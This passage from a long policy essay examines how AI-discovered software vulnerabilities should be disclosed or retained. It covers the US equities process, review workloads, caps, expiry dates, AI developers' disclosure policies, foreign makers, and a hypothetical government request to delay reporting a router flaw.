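No published government rule stops NSA from using a flaw it finds this way for spying or attack. Anthropic could forbid such use by contract, but its public dispute with the Pentagon was about other uses. The Financial Times report, if correct, suggests that Anthropic has agreed to some offensive work.

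**An agency receives a report.** Suppose a Californian company's AI finds a flaw in the file-transfer program from Dublin. The company reports it to both Gold Eagle and the program's maker on day 1, and the maker releases a patch on day 30. The government helps get the flaw fixed and never decides to keep it. The charter lets government researchers skip the review for flaws they intend to disclose quickly, and CISA will probably treat clearinghouse reports the same way.

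But if NSA could read the report on day 2, it would have four weeks to break into servers that run the program, and longer against organizations that were slow to install the patch. When volunteers maintain the software, a patch can take months. The equities process was built to decide whether to tell the maker about a flaw. Once somebody has told the maker, the board may have nothing left to decide, even though an agency can still use the flaw.

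CISA addressed part of this problem in 2020, when it ordered federal agencies to publish policies for outsiders who find flaws in the agencies' systems (CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*). Under that directive, CISA promised not to send the bugs it collects to the equities process (Bradbury, *CISA launches security bug reporting program*), so they would not be considered for retention. No published statement extends that promise to Gold Eagle, whose reports mostly concern commercial and open-source products, where retention is more tempting. Even a report that never goes to the board could still reach NSA.

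The 2015 information-sharing law comes closest to a ban. It allows agencies to use threat information that companies share under it only for listed purposes, such as protecting computer systems, preventing deaths and prosecuting certain crimes, and the list does not include collecting foreign intelligence. This should stop the NSA from using a company's report to read a foreign ministry's mail, if the report counts as information shared under the law and Congress keeps the law in force. An agency might still argue that breaking into a foreign hacker's server protects American systems.

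If a confidentiality agreement lets the government tell only the software's maker until a patch exists, the flaw still gets fixed, but if the agreement forbids telling the maker, the charter's exemption can apply. A company might want such a ban for a flaw in its own product to avoid embarrassment, though it could then fix the flaw itself. The ban would be much more worrying from a company that had found a flaw in somebody else's product.

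The day after Gold Eagle's launch, NSA joined CISA and British, Dutch and Japanese bodies in publishing guidance on handling reports of software flaws, according to Inside Privacy's *White House launches Gold Eagle AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. The guidance describes good practice for disclosure programs. It is welcome from an agency that also exploits such flaws, but it doesn't bind NSA's hackers.

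When an agency has a model before release, the charter applies to the flaws it finds with that model as it does to any others, but the charter's timetable is too slow for a 30-day head start. Suppose NSA gets a new model on day 0, finds a flaw on day 10 and submits it at once. If the departments disagree, the first 13 business days of consultation last until about day 28, and the board may not meet for another month. The model reaches the trusted partners on day 30. NSA could follow every step of the charter and still be almost alone in knowing about the flaw for most of the 30 days.

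The order refers to "use, and nondisclosure requirements" for this early access. These are meant to protect developers, who don't want rivals to learn about an unreleased model. Depending on how a company and the government write the terms, the requirements could also keep the model's findings secret and therefore out of review. The same phrase lets a company demand that agencies use the model only for testing and defense, but the order does not require such a term, and no published rule supplies one if the company doesn't ask.

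Early access is less useful for building a long-lived stockpile than it may seem, because Microsoft and other partners can search their own code once they have the model and are likely to find many of the same flaws. NSA would therefore have to expect a much higher rate of rediscovery than RAND measured in 2017. This strengthens the case for reporting the flaws immediately, but it also gives an agency that wants to use them a reason to do so quickly.

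## From September 2026: proposals to decide thousands of cases by rule

Jason Healey and Daniel argued in *After the Flood* on September 21, 2026, that the US government must change how it keeps flaws for offensive operations because AI will soon find so many. They also recall that NSA's own hackers thought some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the software's makers.

Others had asked for changes that summer. Rapid7's *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026) summarizes a paper that the security company presented at a White House consultation in June. The paper called for updates to the equities process and money for the flaw databases, among other changes. Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) includes the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official. She described a growing tension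 between offensive and defensive interests, and wanted governments, software makers and infrastructure operators to coordinate patching on a large scale.

The argument for keeping more flaws has an earlier source in *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), which called zero-days a strategic resource and asked whether the United States could obtain enough of them for the operations it wants to run, especially against China. If zero-days are scarce, a rule that sends thousands to software makers gives up something valuable. But the AI models that find flaws by the thousand also make it cheaper to replace a lost one, so supply is probably less of a worry than it was in 2025.

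Syed and Khan would keep a person in charge of every disclosure. In their design, AI can help prepare a case but has no authority to release anything, and a person's approval covers only one exact version of the case. This guards against mistaken releases, but it saves reviewers little time because somebody still has to decide each case.

### What it would cost to review 10,000 flaws

Anthropic alone had nearly 38,000 candidate flaws by November. If US agencies learned of 10,000 new flaws in a year, and an analyst needed half an hour to read each report and form a view, one agency would spend 5,000 hours, or nearly three working years of 1,800 hours each. If all ten members of the Equities Review Board did the same, they would spend 50,000 hours, or about 28 working years.

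A defender of case-by-case review can fairly say that the US government should hire the 28 analysts, which is not many for a government. But that estimate is based on half an hour per flaw, which is optimistic. The analysts in RAND's 2017 study needed 30 to 45 minutes just to check whether a flaw had become public. Flaws also arrive in batches. If all 10,000 came at once, each agency would need 125 people to answer within the charter's five business days, even at half an hour per flaw.

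The board is harder to enlarge than the staff. Suppose its senior officials meet for three hours a month and spend ten minutes on each disputed flaw. They can then settle 18 a month. If agencies disagree about only 5 percent of the 10,000 flaws, the board will need more than two years to settle the resulting 500 cases.

### Disclosure unless an agency nominates the flaw

The present charter favors disclosure, but officials still have to process each flaw before anyone tells the software's maker. Under a stricter default, every flaw would go into a shared log, and agencies would have perhaps five business days to nominate it for review. If none did, a program would automatically report the flaw to the maker. An agency that missed the deadline would lose the chance to keep the flaw secret, whereas today a delay postpones disclosure.

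*When AI Finds a Software Flaw, Who Decides* (Schlangen, 2026) proposes a version of this for the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. Congress would establish a presumption that software makers are told of flaws immediately, and an agency that wanted a delay for operational reasons would have to refer the flaw to the equities process. Only the few flaws that an agency wants to use would then be reviewed individually.

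Schlangen also wants Congress to make Gold Eagle record where each confirmed, nonpublic finding came from. In Schlangen's example, a company reports a flaw in a widely used network appliance, and an independent researcher reports the same flaw later that day. Recording both reports would make it harder for an agency to later treat the flaw as its own secret discovery.

An agency could get around the default by nominating everything in the products it cares about, such as all of Windows. A limit on nominations would stop that. An agency could also leave AI findings unconfirmed, which is harder to prevent, because the five days start only when somebody logs a flaw. Logging every finding on the day the model produces it would prevent that, but makers would then automatically receive thousands of false alarms. A separate deadline for confirming findings seems better, although an agency short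 of staff would often miss it even when acting in good faith.

The default also moves work from the government to the people who fix software. Around September 1, according to *Policy Pulse*, Anthropic had reported 2,300 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 421 patches. Over the next two months, the company made roughly thirteen more reports for each additional patch. An opinion article in CyberScoop warned that a clearinghouse is "just automating bigger backlogs" if it doesn't pick out the credible, exploitable and consequential flaws. The government could send volunteers smaller batches, starting with the worst flaws, but it would then be holding the rest, and its hackers might be able to read them.

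### Rules by product or severity

Officials could also decide once for a whole class of flaws. They might always disclose flaws in medical devices, or in firewalls and other security products. Under a rule for security products, Cisco would have learned of the flaw in its firewalls years before the Shadow Brokers published NSA's exploit for it. A class rule is quick to apply, and outsiders can read and object to it. That would answer part of the complaint in *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Kenway and Garcia, 2021) that the equities process lacked accountability, transparency and public trust.

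The government already uses rules like this for patching. In May, Lawfare reported that CISA was considering cutting the default deadline for fixing actively exploited flaws in government systems from three weeks to as little as three days. Evidence that attackers are using a flaw sets the deadline, and no committee has to meet. An equities rule could similarly require that any retained flaw that turns up in somebody else's attack be disclosed to the software's maker that day. The present charter instead gives board members one business day to decide again.

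Product classes are easy to manipulate because products share code. The hypothetical image library is in American phones and may also be in a foreign army's radios. An agency that wants to keep the flaw can classify it as a radio flaw.

Severity classes have a similar weakness even when everyone is honest. The image flaw's score of 8.8 is based on the attacker gaining full control of the program. An analyst considering a phone that isolates its image-reading code could reasonably rate the damage to secrecy, integrity and availability as low, which would reduce the score to 6.3. If the rule is to disclose everything scored 7 or higher, the maker would be told about the flaw under the first score but not under the second.

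Sorting by class can also hide a backlog. According to Rapid7, the US standards agency NIST acknowledged in April that its National Vulnerability Database couldn't keep pace, and began using risk to choose which entries to add data to. *Policy Pulse* reported that NIST then reclassified 29,000 waiting entries as "Not Scheduled". That may have been the right choice with the staff available, but defenders who use the affected products still lack the extra data. An equities rule with a "low priority" class could similarly leave flaws unreported for years without anyone having decided to keep them secret.

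### A limit on the stock

A government could cap the number of flaws it keeps, say at 50. Once the stock is full, an agency that wants to add a flaw has to give one up, so it must compare the new flaw with those it already holds, which the present board has no such reason to do. A cap also limits the combined risk that Britain's inspectors asked GCHQ about. The idea of examining the stock as a whole predates AI search. Gaudion took it up in *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024), in response to the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks.

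Keeping only 50 flaws would not be a great hardship for NSA if Healey was right in 2016 that it held dozens. It would still be risky, because even at RAND's low rediscovery rate, there is about a 95 percent chance that somebody else would find at least one of the 50 within a year.

A simple cap on the number of flaws an agency may keep also gives it a reason to keep the most powerful ones, which often endanger the most people. A flaw in Windows counts the same as a flaw in a router sold in a single country. The government could instead score each flaw by how many of its own citizens' machines the flaw exposes, and cap the total score. That fits the purpose better, but it depends on estimates of exposure that even software makers struggle to produce.

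The other way to get around a cap is to have someone else hold the flaws. A contractor could keep them and sell access to the exploits, or an allied agency could keep the flaws and share them. Unless a cap covers these arrangements, it would mostly change who holds the flaws.

### Expiry dates

Under the present charter, a flaw stays secret after its yearly review unless the board reverses its decision. With automatic expiry, permission to keep a flaw secret would end on a fixed date, and software would then send the report to the maker unless officials had renewed the permission. If NSA used the flaw behind EternalBlue for more than five years, it would have had to get about five renewals under a one-year limit.

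Google's Project Zero already discloses flaws after a fixed period, but that period starts when the software's maker learns of the flaw. An agency's period would run while the maker knows nothing, which is a reason to keep it short. Six months would roughly match Epoch AI's estimate of how far downloadable models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity.

Officials can still renew permissions out of habit. An agency might also use a flaw more heavily as its expiry date approaches, which would raise the chance that a victim catches the exploit and reuses it. Or it might let the permission for one flaw expire and keep a similar flaw found in the same search. Anthropic's unenforced deadlines showed that an expiry date works only if the report goes out by default.

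### What software can sort

Software has been cutting down long lists of flaws for more than a decade. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, gives the example of Mayhem, an automated system that in 2014 found nearly 14,000 flaws in Debian, a version of Linux, and narrowed them to 250 that were new and so deserved priority. At the same ratio, which may not hold for other searches, 10,000 findings would shrink to about 180. Software is well suited to checking whether flaws are new, because the equities process covers only new flaws and a program can search public records much faster than a person can.

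Ranking the new flaws takes more judgment, but part of it is already routine. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute worked with CISA on a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which replaces a single score with a decision tree. An analyst using CISA's version answers four questions:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or has anyone published a working example?
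- Could an attacker automate the attack across many targets?
- Would the attacker get partial or total control of the software?
- How much do the organization's work and the public's well-being depend on the product?

The tree has 36 combinations of answers, and each leads to one of four instructions: Track, Track*, Attend or Act. "Track" means handling the flaw through normal updates, while "Act" means bringing in the organization's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible. CISA publishes answers to the first three questions with many CVE entries. The fourth answer depends on who uses the product. According to SecurityWeek, CISA's directive BOD 26-04 also requires local knowledge, because agencies must consider whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in their own setup.

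An AI model could therefore draft most of the defensive side of an equities decision. It could test whether an exploit works and how much control it gives, and search for products that contain the vulnerable code. SSVC does not cover the offensive side, such as the value of reading a foreign ministry's mail. Other ranking tools work badly for secret flaws. Rapid7 points out that CISA's catalog of exploited flaws lists a flaw only after it has been used in an attack, and that the main system for predicting exploitation was trained on attackers' behavior from before they had AI.

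Models also make mistakes, so people would have to check their work. *Policy Pulse* notes that curl's lead developer confirmed only one of the five vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview first claimed to have found in his code. Exaggerated reports waste time, but a serious flaw ranked too low can wait months.

Suppose software picks 500 of the 10,000 flaws for people to read, and reviewers also read 300 chosen at random from the other 9,500. If they find no errors in those 300, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent (a rule of thumb divides three by the sample size). That limit still allows for up to about 95 errors among the 9,500. To lower it to 0.1 percent, they would have to read 3,000 flaws without finding an error, which would take 1,500 hours.

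The sample has to be random, and reviewers should draw it after the software has finished sorting. Otherwise an agency could learn which cases people will check, take care with those and neglect the rest. An agency can also influence the ranking by leaving out of its report how to exploit a flaw, which makes the flaw look less serious.

### Many reports of one mistake

Some of the 10,000 reports will describe the same mistake. Two findings in one program probably share a root cause if a single patch fixes both, and software can test that by applying the patch and rerunning both crashes. If each mistake produces four reports on average, the agencies have 2,500 decisions instead of 10,000, and the makers get fewer emails.

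Agencies also need to decide on related flaws together for safety. When a maker fixes one flaw, other people look for similar ones nearby, as Google did in SQLite. An agency that discloses one related flaw and keeps another should expect someone else to find the second soon, and should worry that an attacker will be first.

If a government also caps the number of flaws it keeps, an agency could use grouping to get around the cap. It could attribute forty loosely related flaws in a phone's image-reading code to one root cause and count them once. The single-patch test would catch this, but only if somebody writes the patch before the decision. Doing so takes time for each retained flaw, but the government would then have a fix ready if the flaw leaked.

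### The same 10,000 flaws under a default rule

Suppose agencies can nominate only 1 percent of the 10,000 flaws and can hold no more than 50 at a time. After five business days, 9,900 reports go to makers and 100 go to the board. If agencies hold no flaws at the start, the board can keep at most 50 of the 100, so makers hear about at least 9,950. If agencies already hold 18, as Healey's assumptions would suggest, they can keep only 32 more unless they give up old ones.

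The labor saved depends on how the agency that wants to use the flaws finds its 100. The table keeps the figure of half an hour per flaw and assumes that one agency makes all the nominations.

| Who reads what | Hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| All ten agencies read all 10,000 flaws | 50,000 | 28 |
| One agency reads all 10,000 and nominates 100, and the other nine read those 100 | 5,450 | 3 |
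| Software picks 500 for the nominating agency, reviewers check 300 others, and the other nine agencies read the 100 nominated | 850 | 0.5 |

The default rule alone saves about nine-tenths of the work, because agencies that don't want to keep flaws no longer read the ones that nobody wants to keep. The agencies could then spend much longer than half an hour on each nominated flaw. If nine agencies each spent four hours on each of the 100 nominated flaws, they would need 3,600 hours, or two working years.

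At 18 cases a meeting, the board would finish the 100 nominations in six months. That is slow if they all arrive together, and the public stays exposed while the board works through them. If agencies could nominate 10 percent, the board would need more than four and a half years to decide 1,000 cases. The limit on nominations therefore affects how long the process takes more than the cap does, and an agency under pressure would probably fight hardest over that limit.

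### Chains of minor flaws, and flaws without a patch

Rules applied to one flaw at a time miss the danger of combining flaws. Suppose one flaw in a browser reveals where it keeps certain data in memory, and another lets an attacker overwrite a few bytes, but only at an address the attacker can't normally guess. An analyst might rate each flaw as minor, but together they could let a web page take over the browser.

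Ten thousand flaws make almost 50 million pairs and about 167 billion groups of three. Software can discard nearly all of these combinations because the flaws are in unrelated products, and models can test many of the rest. People still have to decide which combinations matter, because that depends on how organizations connect their systems. Rapid7 wants public records of flaws to include data on the risk that attackers will chain them together. That would help with published flaws, but an agency would have to do the same work in secret for the flaws it keeps. It would also have to repeat the work as new flaws turn up, because a new flaw can make a fairly harmless retained one dangerous.

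Default disclosure would break some chains that agencies use, because the minor flaws would be reported to software makers while the serious one stayed secret. An agency would then have a reason to nominate every minor flaw its exploits depend on. Counting a whole chain as one nomination would be fairer to the agency, but would also let the agency cover more flaws within the limit.

Weaknesses in encryption are an even harder case. On December 2, NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use, and said there was no immediate, widespread threat. NSA told owners of classified systems to speed up their move to algorithms designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that officials did not identify the weak encryption. NIST,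 which sets the civilian standards, also named no algorithms in its statement the next day. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret.

A weakness in an algorithm can affect thousands of products from different makers, and there may be no patch except a new algorithm. Default disclosure would mean telling so many companies that the weakness would soon become public. Under a cap, the weakness would count as one flaw, however many systems relied on the algorithm. With a one-year expiry date, the details could come out before banks and hospitals had replaced the algorithm. If officials could extend the date for as long as anyone still used it, an agency that wanted to read encrypted messages would have an excuse to keep the weakness secret for years.

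## Who should decide, and what happens when a government wants a flaw left open

An AI company that finds a flaw decides first what happens to it, because for a while nobody else knows the flaw exists. Various people want to move some or all of that decision to the software's maker, an interagency board, a civilian agency, an independent coordinator or an international body. The table compares these six possible decision-makers, using a flaw in widely used commercial software as the example.

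| Who decides | Knowledge | Speed | Conflict of interest | Accountable to | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Strong on the flaw, weak on who uses the software | Hours | Sells to governments and software makers | Its owners | Any maker it chooses to contact |
| Maker or maintainer | Strong on the code, partial on users | Days to months | Embarrassment and the cost of a fix | Customers, some regulators | Wherever people use the product |
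| Interagency board | Strong on foreign hackers, weak on private users | Weeks | Most members are spy agencies or contain one | The president, congressional committees | No authority over foreign makers |
| Civilian agency | Good on infrastructure | Days, if it has the staff | Shares a president with the spy agencies | Congress | Through allied agencies |
| Independent coordinator | Good on makers, limited on attackers | Days to weeks | Depends on who pays | Its funder | Good where makers trust it |
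| International body | Whatever members share | Probably the slowest | Members spy on one another | Unclear | Widest on paper |

### The case for and against each

The AI companies in effect argue that they should decide, by writing disclosure policies that give them the final say. They do know the most about the flaws at the start, and any outside reviewer would need time to catch up. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November, describes one automated run on the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The run confirmed 948 flaws that let someone with limited access to a machine take it over, and produced patches for them. It cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

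But nobody can hold the companies to their policies. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) commits the company to no publication deadlines, lets it deviate from the policy, and gives no one else any rights. Anthropic does set deadlines, but in June VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed the company's 90-day limit without publication and 168 more due to reach it within a month.

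OpenAI would let maintainers make the final decision about who gets early notice, and Anthropic generally accepts a maintainer's view of how severe a flaw is. Deferring to maintainers makes sense because they have to write or approve the fix, but it works badly when the software's maker would rather not hear about the flaw, as in the years before disclosure deadlines, or when nobody answers. According to Coopersmith, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports by November, though some of the other 1,452 were recent.

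Officials such as Rob Joyce have defended the interagency board, and Schlangen would retain it for the few flaws an agency wants to keep secret. Its members can see classified intelligence about foreign hackers, which no company has in full. But the board is slow, most of its seats belong to spy agencies or to departments that contain one, and it can't review a flaw that a company keeps from the government.

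Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake wanted Homeland Security to run the board's secretariat, and the sponsors of the PATCH Act wanted its secretary to chair the board. A civilian agency has no hackers who want to use the flaw, and infrastructure operators already work with Homeland Security. Yet civilian management doesn't guarantee prompt disclosure. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) points out that the White House never said how long findings would stay among the participants in its clearinghouse, or whether a software company could warn its own customers in the meantime. Companies can also use the new state and private programs that *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes alongside the federal one.

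Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator when a maintainer doesn't answer, and in April it suggested an independent body might take over more of the work. The coordinator CERT/CC has decades of experience and no commercial interest, but its independence is less clear because the Defense Department sponsors the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses it. Coordinators also can't make anyone write a patch, and none has the staff to handle the flaws that several AI companies find.

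Melissa Hathaway, the former White House official, proposes coordination that is international as well as national, according to the abstract that Schneier posted. Syed and Khan offer a way for organizations that distrust each other to keep a common record. Each holds a copy of the log, and an entry counts only if enough of them sign it. With four organizations, three must sign. Any two groups of three share at least two members, so if one organization is dishonest, an honest one would still notice two conflicting versions of a decision. When Syed and Khan removed the rule that confirmations must come from separate organizations, their software let through 50 of the 650 improper requests it had previously refused.

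Politics is the obstacle to an international body of this kind. The nearest existing example is FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, which suspended Huawei in 2019 because of American export restrictions and suspended Russian and Belarusian teams in 2022. A body that loses members in every crisis will lack them where governments are most tempted to keep flaws open.

The decision can be divided among these candidates. The AI developer can decide how to word a report and how many to send at once, the software's maker can control the patch, and a coordinator can settle disputes over publication. When a government wants a report held back so that it can use the flaw, neither the agency that wants the flaw nor a company that sells to that agency should have the final say. In the United States, the best choice would be a civilian official with the power to refuse, but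 no such post exists.

### The developer's own interests

Governments are among the developers' customers. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that the Pentagon was using Mythos to find and patch flaws across the US government while racing to stop using Anthropic's products. A company trying to keep or win back such a large customer has a reason to agree to its requests.

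OpenAI also has a personal tie to the government through Paul Nakasone, a board member who led the NSA and US Cyber Command from 2018 to 2024 (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'*). Nothing suggests that he has influenced the handling of any flaw, and his experience is useful to a company that foreign hackers want to break into. But OpenAI's disclosure policy has no rule about who steps aside when someone's former employer makes a request, which a public body would normally have.

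Some customers also hear about flaws before other people. This is unavoidable when a Glasswing partner searches its own code, but partners also share open-source libraries with thousands of other companies. Anthropic's early agreements with partners kept their findings confidential. An Anthropic spokesperson said the partners had asked for this, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. After complaints that a few large companies were withholding vital information, Anthropic changed the agreements so that partners could tell other firms, government agencies, maintainers, journalists and the public.

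In the PHP case, Cloudflare helped prepare protections before the flaws became public, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. That helped the websites behind Cloudflare's network and possibly Cloudflare's business. OpenAI promises to apply the same criteria to comparable organizations. In October, Anthropic picked eleven firms for a program that brings its models to defenders of industrial equipment, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (2026). There is no evidence that anyone has sold early notice of flaws, but it is valuable, and the companies that give it also sell other things to the firms that want it.

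OpenAI also checks whether it uses the affected product itself and alerts its own teams. Any sensible company would do this, but it means the developer may be protected while it is still deciding when to tell everyone else about the flaw.

Publicity has a more mixed effect. Developers get more of it for finding many flaws, or flaws in famous software, which may be why an obscure but important library gets less attention than a browser. But a company gets no publicity from a flaw that it quietly leaves open for a spy agency, so a developer who wants attention has a reason to disclose, which serves the public.

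### Flaws in Chinese and Russian software

Anthropic's access rules prevent a Chinese router maker from running Mythos on its own code, even though people in Ohio may own its routers and attackers may soon have a model just as good. For the maker to learn of the flaws in time, someone else has to find and report them.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's disclosure policy mentions the software maker's country. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers open-source software, but it covers closed-source software only when Anthropic has permission to examine it. A Chinese firm that can't use the model is unlikely to have given permission, so the policy mostly leaves Chinese closed-source software unsearched. OpenAI's policy includes commercial products. It also lets OpenAI report flaws to official bodies "within and outside the United States"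 that collect and distribute information about them. That description fits both Britain's NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, and China's industry ministry.

The best reason not to report a flaw to a Chinese maker is China's two-day rule, because the security services would probably see the flaw before a patch existed. But any maker that sells in China can face the same rule, including the one in Dublin. Refusing to report to Chinese makers would therefore keep only some flaws from the security services, and it would leave the routers in Ohio vulnerable. It would also give foreign makers good reason to treat American AI companies as an arm of the US government.

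American law mostly permits such reports. When the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Huawei in 2020, it kept an exception that lets people tell the company about security flaws as part of research needed to keep existing networks running. The law is less clear for sanctioned firms, such as the Russian security company Positive Technologies. The sanctions law exempts informational materials, but the Treasury has long read that exemption to exclude material made to order, and it is unsettled whether the exemption covers a report written for one company.

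A developer should therefore report flaws based on who uses the software, regardless of the maker's nationality. When the maker is Chinese, the developer can reduce the risk by including a patch or workaround, telling a coordinator outside China on the same day, and leaving out a working exploit. Leaving out the exploit can slow the fix, though, because makers fix flaws faster when they can reproduce them.

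Software that only a hostile army uses is the exception. Reporting its flaws would protect no civilians, and telling the NSA about them instead would make the developer a supplier of cyberweapons. The developer can avoid both options by not searching such software.

### A router flaw and a request to wait

Suppose an AI company in California examines the software in a Taiwanese router with the maker's permission. Four million homes and small offices use this model, a quarter of them in the United States. On Monday the AI finds a mistake in the login page that lets anyone on the internet run commands on the router without a password. The company plans to tell the maker on Tuesday. But an American intelligence agency hears about the flaw from one of the company's engineers, and on Monday evening an official calls the company and asks it to wait 90 days. He says the agency could read an arms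 smuggler's mail through one of these routers and that lives depend on it.

A government agency may ask an AI developer to delay disclosing a flaw, and the developer may agree. No general American law requires someone who finds a flaw in another company's product to report it. The developers' policies wouldn't prevent a delay either. Anthropic's policy allows exceptions to its publication deadlines for a "compelling security-related reason", but doesn't state who can invoke one or for how long. OpenAI has no publication deadlines.

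The agency now knows of a new flaw that isn't public, so under the 2017 charter it should submit the flaw to the interagency board. The official is in effect asking for a private decision to keep the flaw secret before the board has met. If he also gets the company to sign a promise not to tell the software's maker, the charter's exemption for such agreements could keep the flaw from ever reaching the board.

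The table sets out what the agency might use if the company refuses.

| Law or rule | What it allows | Could it stop the report? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526, on classified information | Officials may classify information that the government owns, produces or controls | Not if the company found the flaw independently; unsettled after a secret briefing |
| Court injunction, limited by the First Amendment | Officials may ask a judge to forbid disclosure | Unlikely; unsettled for a private report with exploit code |
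| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, section 702 | Officials may order a communications provider to help collect foreigners' messages, in secret | Probably not; no public ruling |
| All Writs Act | A judge may order a third party to help carry out a court's order, such as a warrant | Unsettled, and mainly of use to the FBI |
| Defense Production Act | The president may make a company give government orders priority | Not by its wording; untested |
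| Defense contract clause 252.204-7000 | The contractor needs approval to release unclassified information about the contract's work | Probably, if the company found the flaw under such a contract |

Free-speech law is the company's best protection. In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States*, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, and put a heavy burden on any government that wants to block publication. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that computer source code is protected speech, though the government may still regulate what code does. The agency's best precedent is *United States v. Progressive*, a 1979 case in which a judge temporarily blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. But he relied partly on a law that makes nuclear weapons information secret no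 matter who produces it, and Congress has passed no similar law for software flaws.

A secret briefing could weaken the company's position. If the official tells staff with security clearances which smuggler the agency is watching, anyone who reveals that classified fact risks prosecution under the Espionage Act. The company can probably still tell the maker about the login page without explaining anything else, but no court has settled how far the agency could argue that reporting the flaw itself reveals the operation. A cautious company would decline the briefing or keep the people who handle disclosure out of it.

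Section 702 is the hardest to assess from outside. An AI company that carries customers' messages might count as a communications provider, especially since Congress widened the definition in 2024. But treating silence about a flaw in another company's router as "assistance" would stretch the law a long way. The company could challenge such an order, but the court hearing the challenge sits in secret, so the public might never learn the answer. The reach of the All Writs Act is equally unresolved. In 2016 the FBI used it to get an order that Apple help unlock the San Bernardino phone, but dropped the case after finding another way in, before any appeals court had ruled.

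Australia's Telecommunications Act lets agencies demand technical help from communications companies, but section 317ZG forbids demands that would prevent a company from fixing a systemic weakness in its security. The router's maker would want similar protection. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets a minister, with a judge's approval, order telecommunications operators to take steps for national security and to keep the order secret. Nobody has shown publicly that the Act can compel silence about another company's flaw.

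The agency might instead ask the router's maker to delay the patch. If the maker sells in the EU, this will become much harder in December 2027. Skadden's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) explains that the Cyber Resilience Act will then require makers to fix flaws without delay. It adds that managers of essential services in the EU can be personally liable for failures in managing cyber risk, which would worry a telephone company that supplies the router to its customers. An AI developer outside these rules is therefore easier for the agency to pressure, and the maker has no duty to fix the flaw as long as it doesn't know about it.

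### What a refusal could cost

The company in California can legally refuse unless a contract or a valid order binds it, but the agency can still hurt the company's business for refusing.

The government can decline to renew contracts and generally doesn't have to explain why it prefers another supplier. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a case about a trash hauler who criticized his county's officials, the Supreme Court held that a government can't end a contract in retaliation for protected speech. But courts weigh the contractor's right to speak against the government's interests, and tend to defer to the government when the interest is national security.

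A procurement ban would do more damage. Federal law lets officials exclude a supplier whose products they consider a supply-chain risk (section 3252 of title 10 and section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code). A developer can challenge an exclusion in court, but the outcome is uncertain. Nine months after the Pentagon moved to cut off Anthropic, the company had won on one designation, had so far lost on the other and was still in court. A smaller developer might not survive that long if it had lost its government customers and its remaining customers were nervous.

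Export rules give the agency limited power over the company, which can write to Taiwan without a license under the controls on hacking tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to restrict certain hacking tools in 2013. The wording was so broad that researchers feared they would need licenses to report flaws across borders. The members added an exemption for vulnerability disclosure in 2017, and the Commerce Department adopted it in 2021.

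An AI developer's models are more exposed to government pressure, as the administration showed in June when it forced Anthropic to take two of its models offline. Resilient Cyber reported that Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft strategist, examined research that supposedly showed a dangerous weakness in one of them, Claude Fable 5. She thought the research showed ordinary defensive work, finding and fixing flaws, and compared the episode to the 2013 controls. After that, an official wouldn't have to make a threat, because a company waiting to release a new model might agree to withhold a router flaw for 90 days to avoid trouble over a product worth billions.

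### The safeguards, tried on the router

If the company accepts only written requests from a named official, a phone call has no effect. The letter should state how long a delay the agency wants, which law it relies on (or that the request is voluntary) and whether the interagency board has the case. The official would then have to submit the flaw to the board or put in writing that he hadn't. Even if he classified the letter, an inspector or a congressional committee could still read it later, which they couldn't do with a phone call.

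A fixed maximum delay has a working precedent. A 2023 rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, requires companies to disclose serious cyberattacks promptly. The attorney general can postpone a disclosure for up to 30 days by stating in writing that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. He can extend the delay by another 30 days, and in extraordinary cases by 60 more. Any further delay requires the Commission's agreement.

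The next table shows how a delay would affect the router if the maker needs 30 days to produce a patch. It uses two of the yearly rediscovery rates from earlier: the corrected Harvard figure of 12.7 percent and the illustrative 50 percent.

| Delay before the report | Patch available | Chance someone else finds the flaw first, at 12.7% a year | At 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (report on day 1) | Day 31 | 1.1% | 5.7% |
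| 14 days | Day 45 | 1.7% | 8.2% |
| 90 days | Day 121 | 4.4% | 20.5% |

At the higher rate, the 90 days would add about 15 percentage points to the chance that somebody else finds a way into four million routers before a patch exists. Fourteen days would add 2.5 points. The lower rate is more plausible if the company used a model that nobody else has. O'Brien warns in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien) that AI companies use their strongest models internally long before release, and may never release some. Rapid7 wants AI laboratories to disclose their models' capabilities in a standard form, which would help a reviewer choose between the two rates.

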